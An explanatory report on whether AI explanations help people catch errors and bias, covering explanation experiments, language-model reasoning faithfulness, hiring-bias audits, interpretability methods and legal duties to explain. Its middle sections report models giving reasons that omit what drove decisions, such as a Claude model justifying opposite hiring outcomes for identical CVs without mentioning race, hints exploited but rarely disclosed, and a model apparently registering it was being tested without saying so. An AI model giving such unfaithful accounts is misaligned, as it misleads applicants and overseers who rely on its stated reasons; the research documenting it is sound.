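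The heatmaps failed even though they pointed to the fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common in patients over 80. In one case, some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, although the highlighted areas lay outside the lungs. Jabbour told the university that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A clinician who saw bright patches over the bones had to work out that bone density indicates age, and that the model was using age as a shortcut.

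### Perceived and actual fairness

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) tested whether explanations help people correct discrimination. They recruited 600 people through Prolific, another website for paid online studies, to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. An AI suggested an answer for each, and participants earned five pence for every correct answer.

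The team trained two simple models, one on words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other on words that predict gender, including pronouns and "husband". The researchers picked biographies on which the models agreed, so everyone got the same 14 recommendations. Eight were right, and the six mistakes all followed the stereotype that men are professors and women are teachers. A third of the participants saw no explanation, and the others saw highlighted words from one of the models.

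| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Fairness rating (1 to 5) | not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |

The differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. The fairness ratings differed by about one standard deviation, which is a very large effect, although both models had made the same mistakes about the same people. Participants had some reason to rate the models differently, because the questions concerned the AI's procedures, including whether it was fair to consider the highlighted words, and many people reasonably object to judging someone's job by their pronouns. But the ratings did not indicate how the model's errors were distributed between men and women.

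Participants who rated the AI least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who rated it most fair. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that participants overrode 4.5 percentage points more recommendations when the explanations highlighted gendered words than when they highlighted job-related ones. They overrode correct and incorrect advice alike, so the extra suspicion did not help them find mistakes.

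The overrides still changed how errors were distributed between women and men. Without explanations, participants mistook 41% of the women professors and 22% of the men professors for teachers, a gap of about 19 percentage points. When they saw gendered words, the gap fell to about 10 points, because they mistook fewer women and more men. When they saw job-related words, the gap grew.

Highlighting gendered words therefore made the decisions fairer by the common measure of comparing error rates. This happened because the AI's mistakes all went in one direction and suspicious participants shifted their decisions in the other. If a model used gender to correct an existing bias, the same suspicion could make its results less fair. The AI had mistaken three of the four women professors for teachers and none of the three men, so participants had already greatly narrowed the gap in error rates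 before they saw any explanation.

### Why a sensitive word stands out and a proxy does not

A reader who sees "husband" highlighted recognises at once that it refers to gender. The gendered vocabulary in Schoeffer and colleagues' study also included "dance", "art" and "engineering", which are closely correlated with gender but do not refer to it. To object to "engineering", a reader has to know that it appears much more often in men's biographies than in women's. An explanation of a single biography does not show this pattern, which exists across thousands of them. The reader can also easily find an innocent reason for the word, since engineering is a subject that professors teach.

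The call-centre applicant who learns that a postcode lowered the score by 0.08 has the same difficulty. The number is correct, but only someone who knows where the two groups live can recognise it as a penalty on one of them. Intuition is also unreliable for judging rules that make no obvious sense, and it can lead people to judge the more honest explanation more harshly. A company that openly uses sex to reduce its errors about women may look worse than one whose model uses hobbies in a way that harms women.

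The gendered explanations mixed obvious words with subtle ones, so the experiment cannot show which words made people suspicious. The group that saw job-related words provides better evidence. Every biography contained "she" or "he", but the highlighting drew no attention to gender, and this group followed the stereotyped mistakes more often than people who saw no explanation. Earlier research on the same collection of biographies found that models that ignored pronouns still made unequal errors about men and women, so the absence of gendered words does not show that a model treats them equally.

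Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that explanations need to tell people more than whether a model uses sensitive information. Error rates for each group would be an obvious addition. They also cite research in which people changed their attitudes to sensitive features after learning that removing those features can leave disadvantaged groups worse off. Their results mean that a company could win acceptance for a biased model by choosing explanations that highlight only words that seem acceptable.

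### Studies in which explanations helped

The latest reviews find some benefit on average. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles about tasks in which people chose between set options. People helped by an AI with explanations did better than people with no help. Comparing AI with and without explanations, which isolates the effect of the explanations, showed only small gains across 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias in their methods tended to report larger gains. The type of explanation, whether feature attributions, counterfactuals or similar past cases, made no significant difference.

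A much larger analysis seems more favourable. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) used AI agents to find and summarise 420 papers about people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, and the gain was larger when the AI provided an explanation. In the experiments that also tested the AI by itself, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

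That last result is weaker evidence for explanations than it appears. Most of the comparison is between studies that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues call it exploratory. Explanations could produce the same pattern just by making people accept the AI's answers more often, because people who agree more with an AI that outperforms them get better results whether or not they understand it. The agents may also have misread papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage.

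The design of a study with favourable results therefore matters a lot. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants saw only correct advice, as stated in the paper's limitations section. Anybody who accepted all of it would have got a perfect score, so the study could not detect over-reliance. Other favourable results concern people's feelings. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment on 118 people in which counterfactual explanations beat two other kinds on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not medical experts. It also describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with a saliency map as well, but the gain from adding the map was not statistically significant.

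There is better evidence that explanations can sometimes improve judgement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes one that deliberately gave clinicians both correct and incorrect recommendations. Those who saw explanations were better overall at accepting the correct recommendations and rejecting the incorrect ones. In the studies where clinicians trusted an AI about as much as it deserved, the review credits relevant explanations that fitted clinical reasoning, signals of the AI's certainty, and feedback on its performance. It found that clinicians relied too much on AI particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

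This fits the exception in Bansal and colleagues' results. An explanation is most likely to expose a mistake when the person already knows enough to recognise it. Explanations are therefore more likely to help a doctor checking a diagnosis of a familiar disease than a recruiter checking a correlation that nobody had noticed before.

### From paid online tasks to real decisions

Online experiments isolate the effect of an explanation well because researchers can randomly assign hundreds of people and give them identical cases. Experiments on professionals are often much smaller. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), for example, studied ten sonographers. A sample that small can reveal a large effect but would usually miss effects as small as those Haag found.

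The online results are strong evidence that an explanation can be clear or accurate and still not help, but weaker evidence about how much it would help someone with experience. Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers, who are paid to do tasks on sites such as Mechanical Turk, tended to gain less from AI than other participants, so the online studies may underestimate the benefits for professionals. But the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study followed a badly biased model despite their medical training.

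Loan officers might use a model's advice better or worse than online workers do. They handle far more cases and may learn how the model tends to behave, but they seldom get the quick feedback that teaches people when to distrust it. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every answer whether it was right. A lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) examined 74 earlier studies and found that only 10 included conditions in which people learned the outcomes. None had tested the effect of feedback by giving it to some participants and withholding it from others.

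A loan officer may also have to justify overriding the software to a manager, whereas a participant in Schoeffer and colleagues' study risked five pence. Having to justify an override could make officers more careful, or more willing to accept a recommendation that comes with a respectable reason. The study's mix of cases also differs from what officers see, because its AI was wrong about 6 of 14 people. Officers who see mistakes only occasionally may stop looking for them.

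Written cases leave out much of what doctors would use to check a model. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* notes that a clinician at the bedside can see signs of distress, changes in the skin and unusual responses. It adds that some of its participants may have rushed through the questionnaire. A doctor with a real patient might therefore catch errors that Jabbour and colleagues' participants missed, though doctors on busy wards also have little time to study a heatmap.

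These experiments are least informative about rejected applicants, because the participants were all judging somebody else. An applicant has more at stake and knows things that no participant could, such as whether the income on file is correct. If it is wrong, an explanation that mentions income could help the applicant find the error. But a rejected woman whose explanation shows only job-related words is in much the same position as Schoeffer and colleagues' participants, and has even less information because she sees only one decision. The participants saw 14 biographies and could have noticed that the AI kept mistaking women professors for teachers.

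## Whether language models state the real reasons for their decisions

An employer can now give a CV to a language model (a neural network that produces text) and ask whether to interview the applicant and why. The reply may cite strong technical experience or an outdated CV format. Reasons like these are much easier to read than a list of feature attributions. But the model has learned from human writing what a good reason for a hiring decision sounds like, so it can write one even when something else led to the decision.

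A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each by running all the text so far through the network. The reasons it writes can therefore influence its decision only if it writes them before deciding, so that they become part of the input. Researchers call this reasoning a chain of thought, and reasoning models are language models with extra training in writing long ones. But when a model assesses a CV, the CV is also part of the input, so the applicant's name can affect the decision, or the choice of reasons, without appearing in the chain of thought.

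### Changing one detail

To test whether a model states its real reasons, researchers give it the same case twice with one detail changed. If the decision changes, they check whether the reasoning mentions the detail. Suppose that adding a hint changes a model's answers to 40 of 100 questions, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 40. The disclosure rate is then 25%. It excludes the other 60 questions because the hint didn't change those answers.

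In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test by adding misleading cues to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention the cues.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, then tested two reasoning models using six kinds of hint on multiple-choice questions. According to Young, the disclosure rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, the model used them more often but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

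Young tested the same kinds of hint on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a newer DeepSeek model had the highest. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, averaging 53.9% when the hint was somebody's suggested answer. These figures are inexact because they depend on what counts as a mention. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

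Planted hints are also unusual in real questions, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* instead uses pairs of questions whose answers should differ, such as whether A is larger than B and whether B is larger than A. A model that answers yes to both, and argues for each, cannot be following its stated reasons consistently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 16.3% of the pairs unfaithfully, and DeepSeek-R1 answered 5.3% unfaithfully.

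None of these rates carries over directly to hiring. A model that readily mentions a hint about a chemistry question may still leave out an applicant's race, because developers train models to avoid discriminatory language.

### A hiring test with realistic details

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) took 111 real CVs from information technology and changed only the names and pronouns to suggest that the applicant was Black or White and male or female. They asked four commercial models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Claude Sonnet) and four downloadable models whom to interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

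With a simple prompt, these instructions worked, and interview rates for Black and White applicants differed by about two percentage points at most. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B favoured Black applicants by 11 points. GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude favoured them by 6 to 9 points when limited to yes-or-no answers.

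Asking these three models to reason first made the gap disappear. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the strongest applicants, roughly the top 10%. The largest gap in any setting was 12 points. Whenever the added details produced a bias, it favoured Black over White applicants and women over men, though the gaps by sex were generally smaller. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the bias, but deleting it made little difference.

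An employer that tested only the simple prompt would have concluded that one instruction solved the problem. The realistic prompts still left out detailed job descriptions, and all the CVs came from one field, so the study does not show how large the gap would be at a particular company.

Karvonen and Marks then searched the models' reasoning for words about race or gender, and also had GPT-4o read it. They found no mention of either. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, in a setting where it favoured Black and female applicants by 10 to 11 points. For 63 CVs, the decision changed with the name and pronouns, but the reasoning never acknowledged race or gender.

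One of these CVs belonged to an IT specialist with a military career and a degree in electrical engineering. When the name on it was Tamika Williams, Claude recommended an interview, saying that the military background showed discipline and that the experience outweighed the poor formatting. When the name was Todd Baker, it recommended rejection, citing the outdated format and the mostly military experience. A manager who read either answer alone would have found it reasonable. An applicant told that the format was the problem might pay someone to redo it, even though Claude had accepted the same format under another name.

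With no mentions in 63 cases, the true disclosure rate in that setting is unlikely to be above 5%. However, a later audit shows why a changed decision does not always mean that race mattered.

### What a changed decision proves

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for entry-level jobs. The applicants in each pair were identical except that one had a name common among Black Americans and the other had a name common among White Americans. GPT-3.5, from 2023, made different decisions about the two applicants in 1,396 pairs. It chose the applicant with the White-sounding name in 953 of these pairs and the one with the Black-sounding name in 443. The racial gap is the difference of 510 pairs divided by the total number of pairs, or 2.12%.

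Nearly a third of the changed decisions therefore went against the overall pattern. Many of these applicants were probably borderline, so almost any change in the text could have tipped the decision. A changed decision for one applicant proves that the name made a difference, but only the imbalance across all the changed decisions shows that race did. Some of Karvonen and Marks's 63 cases may have been accidents of this kind, and a truthful explanation of those decisions would not have mentioned race. But the 63 cannot all have been accidents, because accidents alone would not have produced a 10-point gap.

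### Newer models and conflicting results

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for details that affect a model's decisions but often go unmentioned in its reasoning. A language model proposed details that might matter and wrote versions of each application with and without them. The researchers kept a detail only if it pushed decisions in one direction and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the decisions that changed. To check the method, they secretly instructed a model to be biased in 40 trials, and the method detected the bias in 34 of them.

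They applied it to seven models, using the same collection of CVs as well as invented loan and university applications. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured Black-sounding names, mostly by 3 to 5 points, and they usually cited neither sex nor race. The search also found effects that a test designed around race and sex would have missed. For example, two models were more likely to approve loan applications written in a formal tone. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed.

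Grok 4.1 Fast was an exception because it often mentioned demographics. For one detail related to race, it did so in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan cases it would note an applicant's background and call it irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues count such a remark as disclosure, so a model could have a high disclosure rate by repeatedly denying a real influence. To find out whether a denial is true, someone still has to change the detail and compare the decisions.

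Other results suggest that some newer models have less bias to disclose. In Gao and colleagues' audit, every model released since 2024 either had no significant racial gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex. But the audit used simple prompts, and Karvonen and Marks's models also looked fair under similar prompts. The models answered in one word, so the audit did not test their stated reasons.

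The direction of the bias varies. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on CVs for jobs in Singapore. The CVs had no names but listed languages, clubs, volunteering and hobbies. Models favoured details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking the models for two or three sentences of reasons before the decision did not reliably make the results fairer, and made the disparities worse for some models.

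Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, found almost no bias in a similar experiment, and argue that a test's design can create bias. They gave nine downloadable models 620 versions of CVs for jobs in Sydney. The models correctly guessed an applicant's background about 76% of the time from descriptions of hobbies and community work alone. When the models had to choose between two applicants, the results implied a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, far below the four-fifths mark. But the models mostly picked whichever applicant came first. When they could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time and the disparity vanished. When the models scored applicants out of 100, any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points.

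This is a serious warning about forced choices, but it does not refute the other findings, because Tan and colleagues allowed ties and swapped the order of the applicants, and Karvonen and Marks had models judge each applicant separately. Chen and Xiao also had little chance of finding bias in shortlisting decisions, because most of their models shortlisted everybody. Their result does show that a model can infer someone's ethnicity without noticeably acting on it.

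None of these studies covers the leading models released in autumn 2026. Results have differed so much between models and prompts that an employer would need to test the specific model and prompt it uses.

### Finding a signal inside the network

If the written reasoning leaves out an influence, researchers may still find it in the network's internal numbers. At each layer, the network represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers can look for a pattern in these activations that tracks a concept such as race.

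Karvonen and Marks fed a downloadable model many short texts that differed in the race or sex of the person described, and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, the combination of activations that best separates the groups. In a made-up network with two activations per token, the average might be (4, 5) for texts about Black people and (2, 5) for texts about White people. These averages differ only in the first activation, so the direction lies along it, and the midpoint is 3.

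Finding such a direction shows that the network contains information about race. It does not show that the network uses this information to decide whom to interview. To test that, the researchers change the signal and see whether the decisions change. If *v* is the list of activations, *u* the direction (scaled to length 1) and *b* the position of the midpoint along it, they replace *v* with

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*

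In the example, the correction would change an applicant's activations from (4.5, 7) to (3, 7), so that the first number has the same neutral value for everyone. Karvonen and Marks made this correction for race and sex together, at every token and every layer. They also adjusted for how much each number usually varies. In early trials they set the signal to zero instead of the midpoint, which left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

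The correction typically reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than one percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. This is good evidence that the signal helped cause the bias, since the researchers changed nothing else. The instructions not to discriminate had failed in the same settings.

In one experiment, the CVs had no names but mentioned an alumni group at either a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. Models favoured the CVs that mentioned historically Black universities. They might have been responding to prestige or location instead of race. But the correction, which the researchers had built from other texts without using these colleges, removed most of the gap, so the models were probably using the college as a proxy for race.

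The correction had side effects, which varied by model. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Change in MMLU score (percentage points) | Applicants accepted before correction | Applicants accepted after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.10 | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.48 | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.11 | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −3.71 | 53.5% | 67.0% |

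The correction moved the two groups closer together, but it also made Gemma-3 12B accept many more applicants overall. The study had no data on job performance, so nobody knows whether the additional applicants would have been good employees. The correction also requires access to a model's activations, so Karvonen and Marks could apply it only to the downloadable models.

### Reading single neurons

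A direction is easy to find when researchers already know which concept to look for. A more ambitious aim is to interpret the network piece by piece. The obvious pieces are its neurons, the individual intermediate numbers that each layer computes. For years most specialists thought this was hopeless because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained second networks to separate the concepts that seemed mixed together, and studied the output of those networks instead of the neurons.

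In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread this evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata says the famous neuron responds to a V shape common to cats and cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate poles. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says the figures depend on what counts as a single job and how much weight weak activity is given.

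*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides separate support from Anthropic. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active in two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both, it makes the word "John" more likely. (The tool is called John the Ripper.) They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

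A description of a neuron is more convincing if it predicts what the neuron will do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. However, random text is an easy comparison, and the team says some neurons really have several unrelated functions.

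Critics question how much this shows. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right because they measure different things. Knowing what nearly every part of a machine does is different from knowing how the parts together produce a result.

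### From a readable neuron to an explained decision

Tamika Williams and Todd Baker had the same military career on their CVs, so a neuron for military service would presumably have been active for both. The neuron's label would not show why Claude treated that career as a strength in one case and a weakness in the other. To explain that, someone would have to trace how the name changed how later parts of the network used the information.

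A language model's decision involves a very large number of parts. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) switched off the least active neurons in 23 models and counted how many each model needed to keep its general predictions nearly as good as before. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed about 14,000 neurons per token. The largest, Gemma-3 27B, which was also in the hiring study, needed about 286,000, or about 286 million neuron activations for a CV of 1,000 tokens.

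Even that count may leave out important activity, because the test allowed the model's average error in predicting text to rise by 2.9%. A bias that changes a few decisions in a hundred, mostly borderline ones, could depend on weak activity that hardly affects average error. No one has shown that such a reduced model would reproduce the full model's hiring decisions, let alone the racial gap in them.

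Some tracing is possible. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that researchers can trace causes through about as few neurons as concepts extracted by a second network. An investigator could also test one suspicion without explaining the whole decision, by searching for neurons that respond to race or sex, switching them off, and seeing whether the interview gap shrinks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons chosen by their labels can change a model's behaviour about as well as specially trained methods, and can help an auditor find behaviours hidden by later training. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than detectors trained on labelled examples, and none of these tests involved hiring.

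Another approach is to translate activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one network to describe a model's activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description, with higher rewards for more accurate reconstructions. The descriptions revealed user traits that the model could infer, including gender, as well as cases where Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to register that it was being tested but did not write this. A tool like this might have found gender in the Tamika Williams case when the reasoning did not mention it.

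But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so a description can be fluent and wrong, just as the reasoning it is meant to check can be. The team therefore confirmed its main examples by other methods. In a hiring case, a description that mentioned gender would show only that the information was present. The investigator would have to change the signal, or the name on the CV, to find out whether it affected the decision.

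## Legal duties to explain and what the cases show

A refused applicant can't rerun a company's model with one detail changed, so what they learn depends mostly on what the law makes the company tell them. American lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s. European law imposes a broader duty, but its meaning was in dispute until 2025.

### The letter to a refused borrower

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a statement that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score or failed to meet internal standards is not enough. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

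The reasons must be factors the lender really used, even when the applicant won't see their relevance. The commentary's example is the age of a car. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a lawful notice can say only "length of residence". That would not have explained the nonintuitive rule in a credit scorecard from around 1980, quoted by Selbst and Barocas, which gave more points to people who had just moved in than to people who had stayed two years.

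The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) explained in *Circular 2022-03* (2022) that Congress hoped requiring lenders to give reasons would discourage discrimination and teach borrowers how to improve their credit or correct a mistake. A short list of factors is most useful for correcting mistakes, since applicants know whether their own details are right.

Employers have lighter duties, and federal law gives a rejected job applicant no general right to reasons. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires notices from anyone who takes adverse action based on a consumer report, including employers, landlords and insurers, as the CFPB noted in *Circular 2023-03* (2023). The notice mainly covers where the report came from and how to dispute it.

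### Turning a score into principal reasons

The commentary accepts various ways of choosing the reasons and describes two. A lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed.

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average, all applicants | Average, applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
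| Credit history | 10 | 25 | 14 |
| Debt | 12 | 18 | 20 |
| Time in job | 19 | 20 | 26 |
| Total | 41 | 63 | 60 |

Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 15 for history, 6 for debt and 1 for time in job. Compared with those who just passed, they are 4, 8 and 7. A lender that gives two reasons would name history and debt using the first comparison, and debt and time in job using the second. Either notice would be accurate, but the applicant would not know that the other was possible.

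The choice also affects what happens to someone who follows the advice. If the applicant raised the scores for history and debt to the general average, the total would be 62 and the lender would approve. Raising the scores for debt and time in job to the level of people who just passed would bring the total to only 56.

For a scorecard, which only adds up points, these shortfalls are the SHAP values with the signs reversed. A lender with a neural network has no points to compare, so it needs a post-hoc method such as SHAP to produce similar numbers. It must then turn the largest into phrases a borrower can read, and this step can change the meaning too.

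### What the CFPB said about complex models

The CFPB said in 2022 that a lender using a complex algorithm owes the same specific reasons as any other lender, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. A footnote came closer than most official documents to making faithful explanations a legal requirement. It said that because post-hoc explanations approximate a model, the lender has to be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible with less interpretable models.

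Regulation B includes a sample form that lists common reasons for refusing credit, and some lenders had treated the list as complete. In a 2023 circular, the CFPB said that a lender can rely on the list only if the reasons it ticks are specific and were the principal reasons for the refusal. For example, if a model rejected an applicant because of their profession, ticking a box about insufficient income would probably break the law.

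The CFPB withdrew the first circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*, on 12 May 2025, according to its entry in the National Consumer Law Center's library. The center counted 67 withdrawn guidance documents in all. The library's entry for the second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03*, does not mention a withdrawal, so that circular appears to still be in effect.

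The withdrawal did not change the statute or Regulation B, and a lender with an opaque model still owes its applicants specific reasons. But lenders have lost the clearest warning that they must check an approximation of the model before relying on it, and borrowers cannot check it themselves.

### Massachusetts and Earnest

In July 2025 the student-loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general. According to the attorney general's office, in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the company had failed to reduce the risk that its AI underwriting models would disproportionately harm non-white and non-citizen applicants.

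The allegations covered different kinds of rule. ABA Banking Journal (2025) describes a three-stage process with "knockout rules" that rejected some applicants early. A knockout rule rejects an applicant on a single fact, such as immigration status, regardless of the rest of the application. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* (2025) lists another disputed input, the cohort default rate (the share of a college's borrowers who default on their loans). The state alleged that using it penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.

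A knockout rule is very easy to explain, but being able to state a reason did not prevent the alleged discrimination. The cohort default rate is harder for a borrower to judge. A notice could accurately give the applicant's college as a reason, but the applicant would need approval rates by race to see a pattern.

Investigators looked at the system as a whole and, according to National Law Review, faulted Earnest for not assessing its models for discriminatory effects. The settlement requires Earnest to develop and maintain a detailed governance structure for its models, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). Because Earnest settled, no court tested the allegations, so the case is better evidence of what a state can demand than of how the models worked.

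### The dispute over a European right to explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the European Union since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

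None of these articles mentions a right to have a decision explained. That right appears only in recital 71, part of the introductory text, which guides interpretation but creates no duties. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the regulation would create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that it did not. They pointed out that the European Parliament had proposed putting the right in a binding article, but the final text left it in the recital. On their reading, a company only had to describe in general how its system worked.

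Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles took the opposite view. They argued that information is meaningful only if it helps a person use their other rights, and that nobody can contest a decision without some idea of why it was made. The drafting history favours Wachter and colleagues, but their reading leaves the right to contest a decision with little practical value.

### SCHUFA

The first major ruling concerned who has to explain. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to meet their obligations. A bank refused a loan to a customer known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When OQ asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score, it disclosed the score and a general outline of its method, but kept the factors and weights secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, because the bank had refused the loan.

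If that argument had succeeded, the customer would have had nobody to ask, because the bank did not know how the score worked and the agency, which did, denied making any decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. Agencies that supply such scores therefore owe people information about the logic behind them.

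The case then went back to Germany. In November 2025 an administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). SCHUFA had meanwhile announced a new score built from 12 published criteria, with points that people can add up themselves. SCHUFA had defended its secrecy for years, yet it was able to offer something close to Rudin's readable models. The litigation was probably one reason for the new score, though SCHUFA also had commercial reasons to win back public trust.

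### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The second case settled what a company has to explain. A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as too poor. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain. The firm challenged the order in court, claiming trade secrecy, and lost in 2019. It had told CK only that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting".

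CK then tried to have the 2019 judgment enforced. Vienna's city council refused, saying the firm had already done enough. She appealed to a Vienna court, which saw clear indications that the firm's explanation was contrary to the facts. The information the firm had given CK showed her to have very good credit, yet the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

An expert appointed by that court wanted the firm to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this, the firm would also have had to list the scores it calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

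In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. Much as Selbst and Powles had, it reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision they don't understand. The Court's adviser had reached the same conclusion in the *Opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour* (2024).

The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step satisfies this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must still explain the decision when the procedure is complex. For a credit profile like CK's, the CJEU suggested that it could be enough to say how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result.

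That suggestion resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed, which can be true and still omit how a trait such as age or sex affected the decision. The words "actually applied" are more demanding, since an account of a simplified imitation of the model would not meet them if the real model worked differently. The Court also held that if the firm's real assessment differed from the one it showed CK, the firm must explain the difference.

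A company can still claim trade secrecy, but it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data. Austrian law had generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that a country may not decide the outcome in advance.

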